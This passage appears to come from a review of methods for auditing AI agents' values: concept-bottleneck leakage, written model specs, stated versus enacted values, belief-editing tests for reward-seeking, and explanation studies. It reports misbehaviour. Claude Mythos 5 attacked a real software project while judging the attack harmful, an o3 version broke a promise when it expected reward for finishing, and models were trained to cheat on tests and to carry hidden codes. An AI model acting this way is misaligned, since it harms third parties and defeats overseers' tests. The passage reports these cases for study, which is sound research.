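The score is also calculated for one concept at a time, so it can miss a message split between two. For example, the network could signal "share" by nudging consent and harm in the same direction and "refuse" by nudging them in opposite directions. Neither value alone would reveal the message. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that would in principle catch this, I(Y; Ĉ | C), which is the information about Y that all the learned concepts together add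 to all the true ones. The paper tests it mainly on synthetic data, where the estimates depended on the choice of classifier and were occasionally negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before f sees it. In the data-sharing example, 0.62 and 0.58 both become "yes", which removes the message about spending but also the warning that consent was doubtful, which the agent would need in order to ask the customer. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the right answer depended on noticing that a concept was uncertain. Accuracy was 99.7% with probabilities and 51.9% with rounded concepts. When they ran g repeatedly with random neurons switched off and averaged the yes-or-no votes, accuracy was 95.2% on this dataset and stayed at chance on the missing digits.

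Rounding is less secure when the list of concepts is long. Twenty yes-or-no answers have over a million possible combinations, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. Parisini and colleagues measured almost no leakage in networks with rounded concepts, but they trained f only on true concepts, so f could not have learned a code from g's outputs.

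Penalizing extra information avoids rounding, but a network that relied on that information becomes less accurate without it, as the Shapes3D results show. Newer designs may do better. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains networks with the concept labels shuffled among the examples, so a network can succeed only by using something other than the concepts. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in this test or a related one, but a design that uses no human concept labels leaked strongly.

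Designers can also add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that f may use alongside the named concepts. This keeps accuracy high and at least lets people see that the unnamed information exists. But Koh and colleagues note that nobody can cleanly change one concept, because the side channel may carry information about it too. If an auditor sets "consent" to "no", the unnamed numbers may still contain a trace of "yes".

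*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) measures this dependence by switching off the side channel and finding the share of decisions that stay the same. By the paper's formula, 1,000 independent test cases are enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points with more than 98% confidence. But even if the share is 95%, the side channel could be deciding every request that raises a real question of consent, if those make up only one request in 20.

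### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, as it usually is. If the list omits "has scales", for example, the network cannot reliably recognise reptiles unless that information reaches f some other way. The argument is especially strong for values, because nobody has a complete list of what matters morally in a decision about someone's data.

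The main experiment tested bird identification, with only 22 of the 112 attributes as concepts. One network had no deliberate leakage. The other had 500 unnamed numbers alongside its 22 concepts, and its training included an extra term that penalised wrong answers when all the concepts were set to their true values. This leaky network identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the other network, and predicted the concepts almost as well. It also responded better to corrections.

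Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky network shared 4.31 of them with the non-leaky network, close to the 4.45 shared by two non-leaky networks trained from different random starts. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.01. This is good evidence that the leaky network still used the named concepts sensibly. It is weaker evidence about what decided any given case, because hundreds of small weights can outweigh five large ones, and much of the gain in accuracy must come from information outside the 22 named concepts.

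The paper concedes that a person who reads the concepts of a leaky network cannot fully reconstruct its reasoning, but argues that this is true of any network with an incomplete concept list, leaky or not. For an auditor, though, explaining the world differs from explaining the network. A network that decides only from 22 concepts may judge birds poorly, but those concepts fully account for what it does. Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite practical conclusion from the same problem, that a task does not suit a concept-based approach if the list is incomplete and nobody can extend it.

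Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that some leaky networks hardly respond to corrections when the list of concepts is incomplete. In the paper's terms, leakage is benign if the network keeps the missing information and stores it separately from the part that people edit. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that this separation is not enough, because f must also use the edited part properly.

The extra training term was meant to ensure that correcting concepts improves the network's performance. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, found in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that it does so only in part. They proved that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when the conditions for benign leakage hold almost exactly. They then trained bird classifiers on sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in random orders.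 With the extra term, the networks did slightly better once all 50 were right, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a point at which the network did worse than with no corrections. A new term that penalises each harmful step cut this to 51.4%, with accuracy still around 78%.

The harm was usually small, and the new term reduced its average peak by 93%. But partial correction is normal, since an overseer who spots a mistake about consent is unlikely to check 49 other concepts before correcting it.

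### Editing a concept that leaks

The agent that shares big spenders' data would pass a simple editing test. If an auditor changes "consent" from 0.62 to 0, the agent refuses to share, and if the auditor changes it from 0.58 to 1, the agent shares, as the concept's name would lead the auditor to expect. The holding-fixed test exposes the fault by showing that two customers who both "probably consented" get different treatment because one spends more. The auditor has to vary spending to find this, but wouldn't know to do so from the concept list.

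The editing test fails too if f is slightly different. For ambiguous messages, f received only numbers near 0.6 during training, so it might have learned to share when the number is between 0.60 and 0.70. If an auditor then set consent to 1, the agent would refuse to share. The shapes network that fell to 33% failed in much the same way, as did some networks in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). In that paper, corrections generally worked best after independent training, and on a set of skin images they increased the error after sequential or joint training.

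In their bird networks, Koh and colleagues kept edits within the range f was trained on by setting a corrected concept to a value near the top or bottom of what g normally produced. In the data-sharing example, though, if g's outputs never went above 0.62, this method would use 0.62 for "yes". The auditor would mean to record that the customer had consented, but f would receive the code for a big spender.

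## How well can values be audited in an agent that has no value module?

An end-to-end agent has no rule for an auditor to read and no named concept to edit. Its developer may still have published a description of how it should behave, and auditors can question the agent, watch it work, retrain copies of it or measure activity inside its network. These methods give some evidence about its values, but none is as easy as reading a spending cap.

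### What a written specification settles

OpenAI has a long document called the Model Spec, which it calls "our public description of how we want our models to behave" in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The October 2026 revision reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic likewise guides its Claude models with a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution.

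An auditor can read these documents as easily as a value module, but they are not components that check each action. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. The Spec affects an action only through what that training left in the weights.

The October revision was therefore an accidental editing test. OpenAI changed the text in a day, but the company said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Likewise, when Neufeld's Pac-Man agent had learned from penalties and had no filter, a new norm had no effect until someone retrained the agent.

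A specification still helps an auditor distinguish behavior the developer intended from behavior it didn't. If a model hides its uncertainty from a user, the auditor can see that OpenAI intended the opposite and look for the cause in the training. The document is less useful for hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do when the decision is difficult. They are also weak test questions, because a model could get them right while ranking the five values in almost any order.

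### Asking for values, then for advice

The easiest audit is to ask the agent what it values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) measured how well the values a model states match the advice it then gives.

GPT-4o rewrote 1,194 situations from six existing datasets as messages that someone might type to a chatbot, which produced 4,941 scenarios. The messages imply values without naming them. In one, a person fears that nearby farmers will lose their corn and asks whether to warn shops, even if the warning crashes prices.

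For each scenario, a model rated a set of values, gave advice immediately and, separately, gave advice after writing out four steps of reasoning. The ratings covered ten values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as security, benevolence and achievement, and showed whether the model thought advice to the user should encourage each value (+1), stay neutral (0) or discourage it (−1). A judge built from two other language models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, labelled each piece of advice on the same scale, with 0 for any value the advice didn't address.

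The main measure, the alignment rate, starts with a score for each label:

score = 2c / (s + a)

Here s is how often the label appears in the stated values, a is how often it appears in the advice, and c is how often it appears in both at once. The alignment rate is the average of the three scores. A perfect match gives 1, and random labels give about 0.3. On a sample of 500 scenarios, the results were:

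| Model | Advice straight away | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |

Reasoning lowered the alignment rate in three models and raised it in Gemini 3 Flash. Across all 4,941 scenarios, GPT-4o's rate fell from 0.451 to 0.422. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, or reasoning that looks principled but does not align the advice with the stated values.

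The differences are small, but too consistent to be chance. A second measure sums the distances between the stated and enacted labels over the ten values and divides by the maximum of 20. With reasoning, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.1685 to 0.1785, so the advice moved away from the stated values by a fifth of a step per scenario, from 3.37 steps to 3.57.

The low overall rates look more worrying, but they may partly result from how the alignment rate is calculated. It gives the three labels equal weight, however rare they are. Suppose a model states that advice should encourage benevolence in 97 of 100 scenarios, stay neutral in two and discourage it in one. Its advice has the same totals, but the three exceptions fall in different scenarios. Stated and enacted values then agree in 94 of the 100 scenarios. The score for "encourage" is 0.97 and the other two scores are 0, so the alignment rate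 is 0.32, barely above random. Rakshit and colleagues report that benevolence and self-direction scored near the random level even though GPT-4o endorsed them often, and the equal weighting could partly explain those scores.

The judge also makes mistakes. Its agreement with human labels was about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement between two people was 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 on the full labels. The judge's errors lower the rates in both columns, but they would produce a difference between the columns only if the judge mislabeled one kind of advice more often.

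All four models are old, and two are very small. Only the most recent, Gemini 3 Flash, improved with reasoning, so the study is poor evidence that reasoning harms current models. It is better evidence that an auditor should not use a model's ratings of its own values to predict its advice.

Rakshit and colleagues also traced which values disappeared between GPT-4o's reasoning and its answer. Stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) carried over more often. Rakshit's team suspects that later training favours socially acceptable answers. But an adviser may also leave out a user's ambition after considering it and deciding that the user's health matters more. In either case, an auditor who read only the reasoning would overestimate how much ambition shaped the advice.

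### Repairing the answer or the reasoning

The same researchers then built a value auditor out of several language models. One version works on the finished advice. The judge extracts the values from a draft, and an auditing step compares them with the model's own ratings and lists any that are missing, exaggerated or contradictory. A planner turns the list into instructions, another model rewrites the draft, and the system keeps the rewrite if it fits the ratings at least as well as the draft did. A second version applies this procedure to the written reasoning and generates new advice from the revised reasoning. A third revises the reasoning first, then the advice too if it still fits the ratings poorly.

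With GPT-4o and up to two rounds of repair, the alignment rates on 500 scenarios were:

| What the system repaired | Alignment rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing, advice straight away | 0.451 |
| Nothing, advice after reasoning | 0.432 |
| The reasoning | 0.444 |
| The reasoning, then the answer if needed | 0.521 |
| The answer | 0.577 |

Repairing the reasoning barely changed the advice. This fits the finding by Somov and colleagues that models often decide without following an edited checklist.

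The size of the improvement from rewriting is doubtful, because the judge that scored the final answers had also guided the rewriting. A system that keeps the highest-rated draft will partly favor drafts that the judge overrates, as a planner does when it searches for highly rated plans. Rakshit and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also had people compare answers without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, people thought the repaired answer matched the target values better than quick advice in 65% of comparisons. Advice from repaired reasoning beat ordinary reasoned advice in 60%, and advice from the combined repair beat it in 71%. These comparisons confirm that repair helps, but people saw far less difference between the two kinds of repair than the judge did. We also can't use these figures to rank the combined repair against answer-only repair, because each was compared with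 a different baseline.

GPT-4o is no longer an end-to-end agent once the rewriting stage is attached, because a separate component changes each answer to fit a readable list of the model's ratings. An operator could replace those ratings with a list written by people, and the result would be an explicit value module that relies on a neural judge.

### An attack the model had called harmful

Advice is a mild test of values, and a harsher one followed a security incident in July 2026. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to its task. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

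Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. They either let the model continue from this edited summary or gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

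After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run where it continued the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

The gap depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in three of the models. The tests also covered only cybersecurity challenges, with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. One strength of the design is that the question and the task started from the same record, so a difference in information cannot explain why the answer and the conduct diverged. Interviews alone would not have warned an auditor about how Mythos 5 behaved on the task.

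### Changing a belief to see what follows

Comparing what an agent says with what it does can reveal a mismatch without showing what the agent is acting on instead. An auditor has to intervene to find that out. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to intervene when there is no module to edit.

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's outputs. A model that aims at what its developers intend and a model that aims at a high score act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they measure this by changing those beliefs.

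Writing the new belief into the prompt doesn't work reliably, because a capable model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. The models were instead trained further on fabricated news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that treat the belief as a fact, with about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents describe only what some party prefers, never how an AI behaves, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.

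Changing one belief at a time gave misleading results. In an early trial, the team had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European Union law preferred a certain coding style, the model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and it adopted the style. Its behaviour looked like deference to the EU. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other and trained two copies of each model. In the first copy, the grader prefers some feature f and the developer prefers the opposite. In the second, they swap preferences. The measure is

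grader gap = (rate of f in the first copy) − (rate of f in the second copy)

A model that always follows the grader scores 1, one that always follows the developer scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences each time.

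| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, if it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, if it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. An auditor who saw it only when it expected a reward for honesty would have judged it fairly honest.

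To check the method, the team trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap correctly identified the party each model was trained to please. The team also measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, adds that a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted far less. This agreed with Redwood's view that the second model had absorbed the cheating less deeply.

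This is an editing test for an agent without a module, and it shows how much work a module saves the auditor. The auditor needs permission to train the model and has to train two copies on about 20 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). The result applies to one conflict on one kind of task. A small gap is also ambiguous, because the model may ignore the grader or may have failed to recall the new belief while working. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some of their test environments.

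### Reading the network's activity

The auditor also has to think of the rival aim before testing for it. Researchers hope that measurements inside the network will reveal aims that are never stated in a model's output. One tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a label, such as "this task is easy to cheat on", from the network's internal activity. Another is steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern of activity and check whether the behaviour changes.

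Højmark and colleagues review two results that Anthropic obtained this way. A monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the Claude Opus 4.8 training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the network represents environments differently depending on how easily it can exploit them for reward. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

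The steering result is more informative for an auditor because it shows that the network used the representation as well as contained it. The 5% is the rate at which the monitor raised alarms, which can differ widely from the rate at which the model was aware of a grader. If the monitor catches 60% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of other episodes, the true rate is also about 5%. If it catches 25% of real cases and never raises a false alarm, the true rate is 20%. If it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary episodes, there may be no real cases. To measure a monitor's success rate, testers need models whose aims they already know, like the three that Højmark and colleagues trained.

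### How many questions does it take?

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out how many queries a tester needs in an idealised case. The robot's reward for a state is a weighted sum of k features, much like the learned value systems in the firefighter simulation. The human's reward function uses the same features, possibly with different weights. The robot is rational, meaning it picks only actions that are best under its own reward function. It counts as exactly aligned if its policy is also the best possible under the human's reward function.

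The two sets of weights don't have to match. Take the fast plan with speed 9 and privacy 2, and the private plan with speed 6 and privacy 8, and suppose the human prefers the private one. The robot will agree if

(6 − 9) × w_speed + (8 − 2) × w_privacy > 0

which holds whenever its weight for privacy is more than half its weight for speed. A larger environment gives one inequality for each pair of a best action and a worse one. The tester can compute the whole list once, discard the redundant inequalities, and use what remains to test any robot.

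How many queries the test takes depends on what the tester can ask for:

| What the robot reveals | Queries for exact verification |
|---|---|
| Its weights | 1 |
| The reward it assigns to particular states | At most k |
| Its estimates of future reward | At most k × (d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to |
| Which of two courses of action it prefers | Often few, such as 2 in a small island-navigation task |
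| Only its actions | No number is enough |

An auditor can't determine a robot's values from its actions, because the robot may choose at random between options it rates equally. If it picks the fast plan, and so fails the test, an average of once in 100 times, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests in a row.

The strong case these figures seem to make for explicit values depends largely on the assumption that the robot is rational, meaning that the weights in its value module determine its actions. If they don't, the single query returns numbers that have no bearing on what the robot does. Asking a language model to rate ten values is similar to asking the robot for its weights, but in the advice study the ratings matched the advice only loosely. One query is therefore enough to check a value module only if the module determines the agent's actions, and an auditor first has to test whether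 it does.

The robot and the human must also mean the same thing by each feature. They don't if the human's "privacy" includes medical details but the robot's covers only names. Brown and colleagues argue that a test built on approximate features can still be useful. In a driving simulation with a simulated human, their best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. A pilot test using real people's preferences was right 72% of the time.

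They also proved that two queries can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments that share the same states and human reward function. But each query reveals the robot's entire policy in an environment the tester designed. For a language model, that would mean revealing its response to every possible conversation.

### The case for leaving values in the weights

Trained values are hard to audit, but that doesn't mean developers should keep them out of the weights. OpenAI argues that models should be trained to understand values because they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Rule checks are weakest in those situations. A trained policy can respond kindly to a bereaved customer even if no one wrote a rule for that case.

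An end-to-end agent also has no boundary where a value module can lose control of the agent's actions. It has no separate planner that can drop an option before the values are applied, and no separate check that has to match actions to rules. Training can influence both messages and tool calls, including kinds of action that a designer forgot to route through a gate. Results can also improve as models improve. For example, GPT-5 broke the airline rules far less often than GPT-4o.

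The argument about boundaries assumes that a network applies the same values wherever it acts, and the replay study is evidence against this. The same weights produced both Mythos 5's judgment that the attack was harmful and the attack itself. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they don't have the information about the training needed to confirm this. An end-to-end agent has no gap between a module and a policy, but it can still behave differently in different settings, and no component shows where the change occurs.

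Trained values are also harder to correct. A developer can edit a faulty rule and test the change the same day. Developers usually fix a fault in the weights by training against the bad behaviour, but Højmark and colleagues warn that this may only change a reward-seeking model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. An auditor who repeated the original test would see the same improvement whether the model had adopted the value or had learned that this test affects its reward.

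## Do explicit values help people find faults in an agent?

A readable value module is of little use to an auditor who reads it and misses what is wrong. Only experiments can show how often that happens, and many experiments on explanations measure something else. Suppose a care robot serves its user a frozen meal and explains why. Researchers could then study four different outcomes:

| Outcome | What they might ask |
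|---|---|
| Preference | Which of these explanations do you like best? |
| Trust | Would you let the robot choose your lunch? |
| Prediction | What will it serve tomorrow if the freezer is empty? |
| Error detection | Was the frozen meal a mistake, and what caused it? |

An auditor mainly needs error detection. Prediction helps, because people can recognise odd conduct more easily if they know what to expect. Trust may move in the wrong direction. Suppose people review 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and explanations make them readier to accept everything:

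| Group | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 720 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 770 |
| Explanations | 855 of 900 | 25 of 100 | 880 |

In this invented case, explanations raise both trust and overall accuracy, but people catch half as many faults.

### Computing an explanation from a log

A faithful explanation reports the factors that produced the action. BDI agents keep their beliefs, goals and plans as data, so software can compute such an explanation from a record of the run. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, designed a method for programs written in AgentSpeak. As the agent runs, it sends a separate program (the explainer) a time-stamped record of its beliefs, the plans it selects and the steps it executes. When someone asks why the agent did something at a given time, the explainer collects three kinds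 of factor:

- **Desires:** the goals of the plans that the step belonged to.
- **Beliefs:** the conditions that let the agent use its chosen plan, and the failed conditions that ruled out others.
- **Valuings:** the preferences that decided between plans when more than one was possible.

Their example is a cleaning robot that picks up some garbage. If its owner asks why it did that instead of exploring further, the answer has one factor of each kind:

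```
time 2   belief    there is garbage at my location
time 2   desire    take the garbage to the bin
time 2   valuing   explore further < take the garbage to the bin
```

For a contrastive question like this one ("why this and not that?"), the explainer omits any factor that supports both options equally, such as a general goal of keeping the building clean. The time stamps matter because the robot picks up garbage many times, and its reasons on one occasion may not apply on another.

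Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* looks for the point where the alternative plan became impossible. In one example, a household robot orders beer online instead of fetching one from the fridge. The method compares the two plans and finds that only the fridge plan requires beer to be in the fridge. It then searches back through the log for the last event that made this condition false, which is the robot deleting its belief that the fridge held beer. If the fridge did hold beer, the owner knows which observation to check. Dennis and Oren's *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* locates such points by having two parties reveal their records of a run to each other until they find a difference.

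When an agent chooses between two plans that were both possible, a search for a blocking event cannot by itself explain the choice, because nothing blocked the plan it rejected. The explanation must then include the agent's valuing of the two plans.

### Where the chain from log to action breaks

With hand-written plans, the explainer applies the same conditions that the program used to select the plan. If the log shows that the program checked for garbage, found some and therefore chose the disposal plan, then its belief that there was garbage contributed to the choice. Winikoff and colleagues argue that, under their assumptions, an explanation may include unnecessary factors but no incorrect ones. The explanation can still be incomplete, because the explainer ignores built-in actions whose effects nobody has described and does not trace complicated inferences. The researchers translated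 the robot's log into the explainer's format by hand and have not finished automating that step.

Valuings need care because the general framework accepts any preference between plans, including one that comes from their order in a file. "I preferred to take the garbage to the bin" could then mean only that a programmer typed that plan first. The explainer for the Jason platform reports a valuing only if the program contains preference information beyond the order. The printed excerpt from the cleaning robot's actual run contains no valuing, because only one of the two plans fitted what the robot had observed.

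The explainer can correctly report a belief that came from a classifier, or a valuing that came from a network's scores, but it cannot trace either one back past the learned component that produced it. If a language model writes the plans during the run, the explainer may also have no stored alternative to compare with the chosen plan, and Winikoff and colleagues warn that such plans may be harder to trace.

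A language model that writes the explanation from scratch adds another risk, because its text may not match the log. It could write a fluent paragraph about health for a meal that the agent chose for its price. Developers can reduce this risk by restricting the model to rewording the factors the explainer computed, which an auditor can then compare with the model's text.

### Which explanations do people prefer?

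Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, surveyed people recruited through university lectures, emails to students and social media. Their analysis of trust covers 74 people. Participants imagined having a phone assistant called SAM. In the scenario, they usually walk or cycle home, but one day SAM buys them a bus ticket without asking, so they press a "please explain" button.

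Each participant rated and ranked five explanations. The beliefs were that no bicycle was available but money was. The valuing was that the bus is faster than walking, which SAM took to matter most to the user. The desire was to let the user catch the bus, and the "link" was that this required a ticket.

| Contents of the explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and a valuing | First |
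| Beliefs, a valuing, a desire and a link | Joint second |
| A valuing only | Joint second |
| Beliefs only | Joint last |
| Beliefs and a desire | Joint last |

Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11. Beliefs multiplied them by 2.3 and desires by 1.7, while a link cut them by about two-thirds. But only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single factor, which some earlier systems used, are too short. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, describes an earlier survey of 109 people in which valuings also made explanations more popular.

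Valuings might plausibly help people find faults too, but the survey did not ask anyone to find an error. If the user cares more about exercise than speed, for example, the valuing reveals SAM's false assumption, whereas the beliefs about bicycles and money do not. The survey did ask about trust, but people who trusted technology in general tended to trust SAM more (a correlation of 0.46), so the trust scores partly reflect respondents' general attitudes to technology.

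### When more explanation means less confidence

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested whether shorter, contrastive answers work better. In one example, an agent has fetched its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation contains six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to the shop's. Explaining why it didn't borrow a colleague's card instead takes only two factors, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, the median length of contrastive explanations stayed about the same while full explanations grew beyond ten factors.

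Winikoff then showed online participants three scenarios with a pancake-making robot and three with a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after excluding those from people who had failed attention checks or given inconsistent answers about trust. At the end, participants in all three groups compared the two kinds of explanation.

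| Scenario | Explanation people preferred | Confidence that the agent acted correctly, full explanation compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Contrastive | No significant difference |
| 3 and 4 | Full | Lower |
| 5 and 6 | No clear preference | No significant difference |

So people preferred full explanations in the same two scenarios where these reduced confidence. Someone who measured only preference would have recommended full explanations there. Trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

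Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations put people off. Each extra reason may also give readers something else to disagree with. Lower confidence was a mistake here because the agents were trustworthy. It would have been right for a faulty agent, but the study did not include one. Winikoff also mentions work by Omeiza and colleagues on self-driving vehicles that comes closer to an auditor's task. In that work, contrastive explanations did not improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but they helped people assign responsibility for a collision or near miss.

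### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

Readable concepts have exposed at least one real fault in a learned agent. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built game-playing agents in three stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their properties. The second uses fixed formulas to compute relations between them, such as the distance between two objects. In the third, a small network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a readable decision tree. Across nine Atari games, the agents performed about as well as ordinary deep networks, although the researchers gave them extra guidance on some games.

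In *Pong*, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The decision tree showed that the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 99%.

The researchers confirmed the fault by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, and an ordinary deep network trained on the normal game failed just as badly. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that appear to influence a network, had not revealed the fault in the deep network. They highlighted both paddles and the ball, which suggested that the network was playing sensibly. An auditor who relied on the maps would probably have approved it.

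The researchers corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use. The agent then learned to play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. The fix was easy to specify because "opponent" was a separate entry in the list, but it took more work than editing a spending cap because it changed the agent's inputs and required training a new policy.

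In another of their games, *Kangaroo*, the fault was closer to a conflict of values. A mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learned to stay there and punch. The researchers used the readable concepts to write an extra reward for getting closer to the joey, and agents guided by it completed the level every time.

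The *Pong* result is good evidence that readable concepts can point to a fault that everyone had missed, even in a game that researchers know very well, but it does not show how often this happens. The people who found the fault had built the agent, and no second team searched for it without the decision tree. The conditions were also favourable because the researchers could read the objects' positions from the game's memory, which is not possible for a concept such as "could cause harm". Since the positions did not come from a trained network, the concept values could not leak hidden information as learned ones do.

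### Clear models and missed mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the kind of controlled comparison that the *Pong* study lacks, though with a model that predicts prices. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with help from the model, a simple formula that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw the formula and its numbers, while others saw only its predictions. The model's rounded prediction was the same across these versions for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

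In the first experiment, 1,250 people considered 12 apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high.

| Outcome | Result for people who saw the formula |
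|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Better than the other groups when the formula used two facts |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments | No significant difference between the clear two-fact formula and the hidden eight-fact one |
| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment | Worse than people who did not see it |

The people who did worse were shown the cause of the error on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, had similar results.

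The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartments. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people who had seen it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

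These participants were members of the public doing a short paid task, and nobody had told them to look for errors. A professional auditor with a week to examine an agent should do better. Even so, the study casts serious doubt on the assumption that faults in a readable module will be obvious. Anthropic's approval test also casts doubt on it, since few testers rejected the dangerous command they were shown.

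The third and fourth experiments also suggest two precautions that would take little effort. An auditor could decide what the agent should have done before reading its reasons. Software could flag unusual cases, such as a patient who asks for help and also asks the agent not to intervene. To test whether the value module itself helps, researchers would have to plant known faults in an agent, give the module to a random half of the auditors, and count the faults found and false alarms raised in each group.

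### What must a useful log contain?

Auditors often start work after something has gone wrong, when the agent's beliefs and settings may have changed. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by Alan Winfield and the Oxford computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot senses and relevant parts of its internal state. Investigators could then work out how and why the robot caused an accident, which they cannot do reliably from its movements alone.

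For an agent with a value module, a log entry for the care robot's lunch decision might look like this (lower scores are better):

```
time       12:04:10
input      camera image 8812; freezer sensor: meal present
beliefs    in_freezer(meal), awake(user)
module     values file, version 14; all four values at 50
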